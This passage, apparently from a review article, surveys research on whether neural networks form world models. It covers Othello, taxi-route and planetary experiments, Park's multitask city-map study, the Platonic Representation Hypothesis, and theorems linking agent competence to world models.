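For worlds with a finite number of states, they give each state a label of 0 or 1 at random and train the network on 100 labelled histories. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels, then compare the predictions for pairs of new histories. Before rescaling, the two scores are

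respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states).

A rescaled score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. If a network based its predictions on the true state, it would make the same prediction after any two histories that lead to the same state, whatever the labels were.

The researchers first applied a version of this test to planets. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted future positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best fit them and found a different formula for each of five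 samples of solar systems, none of which resembled Newton's. When they applied the same procedure to a simple model that received the true masses and positions, they recovered Newton's law every time.

Part of this failure may come from the choice of task. The simulated planets are much lighter than their stars and don't affect each other, so a planet's mass has almost no influence on its path. A model would not need to represent that mass to predict positions perfectly, but the force depends on it. The researchers reduced this problem by giving the network two force values from every test system. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range. It also produced a wrong law, so the missing masses are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

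Two further experiments test exploratory data more directly. In the first, networks learned from uniformly random moves (left, right or stay) along a line of up to five positions. With five positions, every network's top prediction was always legal. But the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, compared with 0.78 and 0.92 for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Random data that covered this tiny world thoroughly were not enough to make the transformer generalize by position. The LSTM's advantage supports the reasoning behind next-latent prediction, because a recurrent network has to compress its history into a fixed set of numbers as it reads.

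In the second experiment, a transformer trained on 20 million Othello games had inductive-bias scores of 0.70 and 0.62. A network that began the labelling task with random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello brought no benefit by this measure. Other results from the study show a large benefit. When both networks learned to tell which colour had more discs, the Othello network reached 95.6% accuracy and the other reached 75.4%. The inductive-bias scores therefore do not reflect some of the Othello network's useful knowledge of the board.

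### Grouping states by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that next-token training leads networks to group states that allow the same next moves, such as junctions 2 and 3 on the small grid. In their tests, the Othello transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing different states with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing states with different legal moves. All five architectures showed the same pattern on both the line and Othello. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often made errors that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

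A network with a correct map could also produce some of this pattern if it gave similar answers for nearby positions. On a line of five positions, the three middle ones share the same legal moves, but they are also close together. They are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for positions with different legal moves, so this network would also confuse them more often. To separate the explanations, the researchers would have to compare pairs of states that are the same distance apart.

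Beckmann and colleagues replied to this finding in 2026. Their taxi network groups intersections by their legal moves but also distinguishes nearly all of them, and the grouping makes some of the network's mistakes harmless. A network can therefore group intersections this way and still have a map. But Beckmann and colleagues tested the network only on the navigation it had learned, so the grouping may still cause errors on a new task.

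Vafa and colleagues' study also cannot show that the objective causes the grouping, because they trained all their networks to predict the next token. Testing this would require training networks on the same data with different objectives. The taxi results provide a small part of that comparison. In the next-latent network, 84.7% of intersections were closest to the average for their own set of legal moves, compared with 88.2% in the next-token network, so changing the objective barely weakened the grouping.

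### Comparing the two levers

In the taxi experiments, the data made the larger difference. Training on random walks instead of noisy shortest routes raised the share of street connections that probes could recover from 12% to 89% and the compression score from 0.05 to 0.52. Switching from next-token to next-latent prediction raised the share from 82% to 95% and the score from 0.52 to 0.56.

The change of objective came second and had less room for improvement, so the raw gains somewhat understate its effect. The change of data removed 88% of the remaining street errors and the change of objective removed 71%, a much smaller gap. For compression errors, though, the figures are 50% and 7%. The random walks also contained more distinct tokens, so their advantage includes the effect of quantity. In the chess experiments, the choice of positions likewise still mattered when the networks learned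 to predict every legal move.

In Detkov and Thomson's worlds, more data helped only when the training objective rewarded the network for combining examples. In one composition world, the researchers varied the number of observed transitions that illustrated the rule. With compositional training, accuracy on the missing transitions was 2% with 31 examples, 24% with 256 and 93% with 922. With next-state training, the network failed at every number of examples tested.

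The contrast with Manhattan also depends on what the data leave out. In a world where R always undoes L, a model can use that rule to infer a missing transition. In a city with one-way streets, it cannot infer that a driver can go south along a block because another driver went north, and no training objective can recover a street that cannot be inferred from the data.

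## Whether many tasks and rule sets merge into one representation

A network trained on more varied routes through a city sees more of its streets. Training can also vary the questions the network must answer about the city, such as how far apart two places are or which lies further north, so that whatever representation it forms has to support more kinds of answer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that variety of tasks pushes networks towards the same representation. Its multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few.

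Suppose a network only has to report the areas of triangles between cities. A map stretched to twice its width and squashed to half its height gives the same areas as the true map, so either map works equally well for this task. If the network must also report distances, the distorted map gives wrong answers unless later layers undo the distortion. Extra tasks therefore determine what information a representation must contain, but they don't strictly determine its format. To fill this gap, Huh and colleagues hypothesize that networks are biased toward simple solutions and that this bias is stronger in larger networks.

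### Seven tasks over one set of cities

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the idea with 5,075 real cities placed on a flat plane. Each city is identified by a random number that gives no clue to its location, and the networks never see the coordinates. They learn to predict the text of questions and their answers one character at a time, such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769".

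The seven tasks are to find the distance between two cities, the area of a triangle, the angle formed by three cities, the compass direction from one city to another, and the perimeter of a shape, and to determine whether a city lies inside a shape and whether two line segments cross. All the answers follow from the same coordinates, so one map would be enough for every task.

Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities differently depending on the task. The distance task produced thread-like structures, the angle task produced a two-dimensional sheet, and the compass direction task produced scattered clusters. A linear probe could still recover the coordinates from most of these networks, so successful probes on two networks do not show that they share a geometry. Training on the crossing task alone failed completely.

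To compare the arrangements, Park used centred kernel alignment (CKA). The activations for each city form one row of a matrix X, from which we subtract the average row. The matrix K = XXᵀ then records how similarly the network represents each pair of cities. If L is the same matrix for another network,

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score is 1 when the arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall size.

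With the crossing task excluded, average scores between single-task networks were as low as 0.48. Pairs of networks trained on two tasks scored above 0.84 in every comparison Park reports. For networks with no task in common, the average in the later layers levelled off near 0.85 when each was trained on two or three tasks. Networks trained on the same two tasks from different random starting weights scored 0.89 or more, so having no task in common made surprisingly little difference.

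It is hard to tell from a CKA score of 0.85 how close to identical two representations are. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which a representation varies most, so a high score can hide the loss of an entire coordinate. On the eight-junction grid, a representation that recorded only each junction's column would score 0.98 against the true map, even though it didn't distinguish the two rows. One that recorded only the row would score 0.20. The network trained on all seven tasks is more direct evidence of a map, because the main directions of variation in its activations showed the layout of the world without any probe.

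The comparison also does not separate the effect of a second task from the effect of more distinct examples. Every network processed 42 million examples, but each task supplied only one million distinct ones. A single-task network therefore saw each example 42 times, while a two-task network saw two million distinct examples 21 times each. Park argues that the single-task networks were already accurate and that their representations had stopped changing early in training, which makes unfinished training an unlikely explanation. The additional distinct examples could still have had an effect, however. Training a network on two million distinct distance questions would help separate the two effects.

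Another sign of sharing is that networks learned the crossing task when Park paired it with any other task, perhaps because they could reuse coordinates they had already learned from the other task. But a second task might also help by getting training past an early plateau, so this result doesn't establish which parts of the network the tasks share.

### New cities outside the shared map

Park then added 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the middle of the Atlantic, and trained the seven-task network further on 100,000 questions about them, all from one task, along with a smaller number of questions about the old cities. If the network kept one map for all its tasks, learning where the new cities are from one kind of question should have let it answer the other kinds.

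Further training on angles improved the model's answers about Atlantis across all tasks, while further training on distances improved only its answers about distances. Missing information cannot explain why the other tasks did not improve, because the distances from a new city to three known cities that are not in a line fix its location exactly.

Distance questions also hurt performance when combined with other tasks. Park trained the network on all 21 pairs of tasks and expected each pair to do as well as the better of its two tasks alone, but pairs that included distance consistently did worse. Park also fitted a linear probe to 4,000 of the old cities and used it to locate the new ones. The errors were almost ten times as large when the further training included distances. A network trained with Atlantis in its data from the start located the Atlantis cities as well as any others, so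 their position in the ocean did not cause the errors.

Park attributes the failure to divergent tasks. A network trained only on a divergent task has a different geometry from networks trained on other single tasks, and further training on that task stores new cities in directions that the other tasks don't use. The similarity between single-task networks partly predicted which tasks would help each other. But Park presents this as a correlation and classifies only one task, distance, as divergent, so we can't yet say whether divergence in general causes the failure. Limited capacity seems an unlikely cause, since a network twice as wide had the same problem.

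A network can therefore use one map for many tasks without updating that map as a whole. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) tests general language models on 17 tasks, one of which gives a model an unstructured text log of a journey and asks for a grid or network map of the places in it. A correct answer would show that the model can assemble a map from local descriptions on request. Testing whether it uses the same map for other tasks would require changing a single place and checking its answers to other kinds of question, as Park did with Atlantis.

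### What networks might be converging on

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* goes well beyond Park's experiment, arguing that networks trained on different data, including images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. Language models that predicted text better also resembled vision models more closely, but the similarity score reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

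Their mathematical argument concerns networks that learn to distinguish observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. Such a network does best when the similarity between two representations equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If each kind of observation corresponds one-to-one with events in the world, these probabilities are the same for images and for text, so both networks end up with the same similarities. Lists of moves violate the assumption, because many lists lead to the same board.

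Even where the assumption holds, the result depends on the behaviour that produced the data. Junctions 2 and 6 on the small grid are neighbours. If "close together" means one move apart, their PMI is 1.15 bits for a uniform random walker but 0.42 bits for a driver who takes the four shortest routes from junction 1 to junction 8 equally often. Two networks trained on these data would converge on different similarities, although the streets are the same. The argument therefore predicts a shared model of the statistics of events, and those statistics reflect the habits of whoever produced the data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not reached a consensus on what the representations converge to.

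The number of tasks may also matter less than their range. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that networks can converge when their tasks together span the underlying representation of the data. On the grid, a thousand questions about a junction's column would never require a network to represent its row. Huh and colleagues also accept that systems built for narrow purposes might not converge, because a shortcut may serve those purposes better than a model of reality.

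### Fractured representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that better performance brings better representations. They hypothesize that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. In a fractured representation, separate parts of the network do the same job in different contexts. For example, one mechanism might handle addition in physics problems and another in calculus. In an entangled representation, functions that should be independent interfere with each other. They call the ideal alternative "unified" and "factored". "Unified" means that the network has one mechanism for each capability, which is a stronger requirement than having one representation for each state.

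The evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's position and outputting its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations without a fixed target. Researchers then trained other networks to draw the same pictures using conventional gradient descent, which makes small corrections to a network's weights. The outputs matched, but the internal parts of the Picbreeder networks often corresponded to recognizable features, while those of the networks trained by gradient descent formed disorganized patchworks. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) recounts that altering the weights of the gradient-descent networks changed their pictures incoherently.

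This matters for exploratory data because a picture has a limited number of pixels, and the trained network had to get all of them right. Covering every input still did not give it an orderly internal representation. Picbreeder explored possible networks, not a world from which to collect training sequences, so its success doesn't support using random walks or random games as training data.

The comparison also changes several things at once, because the Picbreeder networks evolved and grew under human selection while the others had a fixed design and a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they used a toy domain and that other uses of gradient descent might avoid the problem. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the human breeders with AI models that can interpret images. A skull image bred this way had a less fractured internal representation than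 those from gradient descent, but the representation did not separate neatly into features such as an opening mouth. Human taste may therefore explain part of the original result.

Park cites fracture as one possible reason for the Atlantis failure, but also suggests that the map may be sound and gradient descent may fail to update it correctly. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

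### When the same moves imply different boards

Park's tasks are all consistent with the same world. Chawla and colleagues studied conflicting rules by training single networks on random games from two versions of Othello. They trained each mixed network on 20 million games of each version, without labeling which version a game came from.

In a version called NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line, so the middle disc of three keeps its colour. The same list of moves can therefore lead to different boards in the two games, and the network often cannot know which game it is predicting. After a history s, the best prediction for a move x is

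P(x | s) = P(g₁ | s) u₁(x) + P(g₂ | s) u₂(x),

where P(g | s) is the probability of each game given the moves so far. The term u(x) is 1 divided by the number of legal moves in that game if x is legal there, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the two games are equally likely and that one allows eight moves and the other ten. A move legal in both should get a probability of 11.25%, a move legal only in the first 6.25%, and a move legal only in the second 5%. A network that kept a single board could not produce these numbers, so merging the two games completely would raise its loss.

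The network used largely the same representation for both games. The probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in most layers, where 1 means identical directions. Edits made with the probe for one game worked nearly as well on the other. The directions for an empty square were almost the same in both games, as expected, since neither game ever empties a square. For the other states, directions differed most on the squares where the two games most often disagree. In the last layer, the probability of disagreement accounted for 95% of the variation in how much the directions differed.

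A small part of the network distinguishes the games. The feed-forward part of layer 4 identifies squares whose state depends on the game being played, and one attention head in layer 5 passes the result on. The researchers edited this circuit during sequences that were still legal in both games, then measured the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one. Without an edit, 48% of that probability was on moves legal in ordinary Othello. This share rose to 68% when they edited the circuit towards ordinary Othello and fell to 1% when they edited it towards NoMidFlip. Editing a comparable attention head had no effect. This is good evidence that the circuit influences which rules the network applies, although the edit towards ordinary Othello was much less effective.

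The results were different for DelFlank, a version of Othello that deletes trapped discs and lets players move next to any of their own. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in ordinary Othello after ten moves. When the researchers gave the network rare longer sequences that remained legal in both games, probes read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with about 67%. The network had largely dropped the DelFlank board, which barely raised its training loss. Whether it keeps two world models thus seems to depend on how often doing so improves its predictions on the training data.

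Edits made with the ordinary-Othello probe also worked well on DelFlank boards, which Chawla and colleagues take as evidence of a shared representation. That inference is weaker here because the two sets of directions had a similarity of about 0.67, so an edit along one is also a substantial edit along the other, and the researchers applied strong edits in all eight layers. A network with two partly overlapping board representations might respond the same way.

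The last variant, Iago, has the rules of ordinary Othello but scrambles the tokens that stand for the squares. The probe directions for the two games were almost perpendicular, with a similarity of 0.03, but the rotation that best aligned them raised the similarity to 0.98. Random directions aligned the same way reached 0.68, which is high because a rotation in 512 dimensions has a lot of freedom, but still well below 0.98. Rotating the activations partway through an ordinary game also made the network predict the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly.

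The network's representations of the two boards had the same structure, but they matched only after a rotation. Two separately trained networks could also pass that test, so the result does not show that one mechanism handles both games. Chawla and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, mOthello (2024), in which games with different vocabularies developed aligned representations only if they shared some tokens. All of the games in *MetaOthello* consisted of random moves, yet the overlap between their representations varied with the rules and the vocabulary. The study used equal mixtures of two games and trained each network only once, so it does not show what happens with many rule systems or with a rare one.

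### What competence at many goals guarantees

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent competent at enough goals must have learned how its world works. Their agent receives a goal of up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another. Its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is the permitted shortfall.

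The proof extracts the world model by offering the agent bets. Suppose that an attempt to drive east from junction 2 works with an unknown probability p, because the car sometimes stalls. We ask the agent to choose between two goals: over a fixed number of attempts, the car succeeds at most k times, or it succeeds more than k times. The agent's first action reveals its choice. As k increases, a competent agent switches from the second goal to the first near the typical number of successes, and dividing that number by the number of attempts gives an estimate of p. Its error is at most

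√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For p = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.07 of the true value. In a deterministic world, p is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero, so an agent that met the conditions would reveal every street exactly.

Those conditions exclude most of the networks in this debate. The agent must observe the state fully, and every state must be reachable from every other. Othello fails the second condition because players never remove discs. The taxi models do not observe their intersection, and each ride gives them one destination rather than a sequence of goals. With only one goal (n = 1), the theorem puts no useful limit on the error. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is competent only at reaching states in the next step, its choices give no information about the transition probabilities.

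An experiment tested the idea on agents trained on random behaviour in a world with 20 states. Agents with more experience could handle longer goals, and the world models extracted from their choices were more accurate, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The experiment varied the amount of random experience but did not compare it with goal-directed experience.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they observe only in part, provided δ is below one half. In the partly observed case, the agent can do no better after its first choice than wander at random until it happens on the right state, because the goals have no time limit. It might reach a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for slowness could make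 the result false, and that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

In both versions, the world model is a set of probabilities that an outsider can calculate from the agent's choices. The agent need not store them in one place or use them to plan. A table listing an action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem, as would a network with a separate mechanism for each kind of goal. Richens and colleagues' result is compatible with the fractured representations that Kumar and colleagues describe, because competence at many goals guarantees that the probabilities can be calculated but not that the agent has merged them into one representation.
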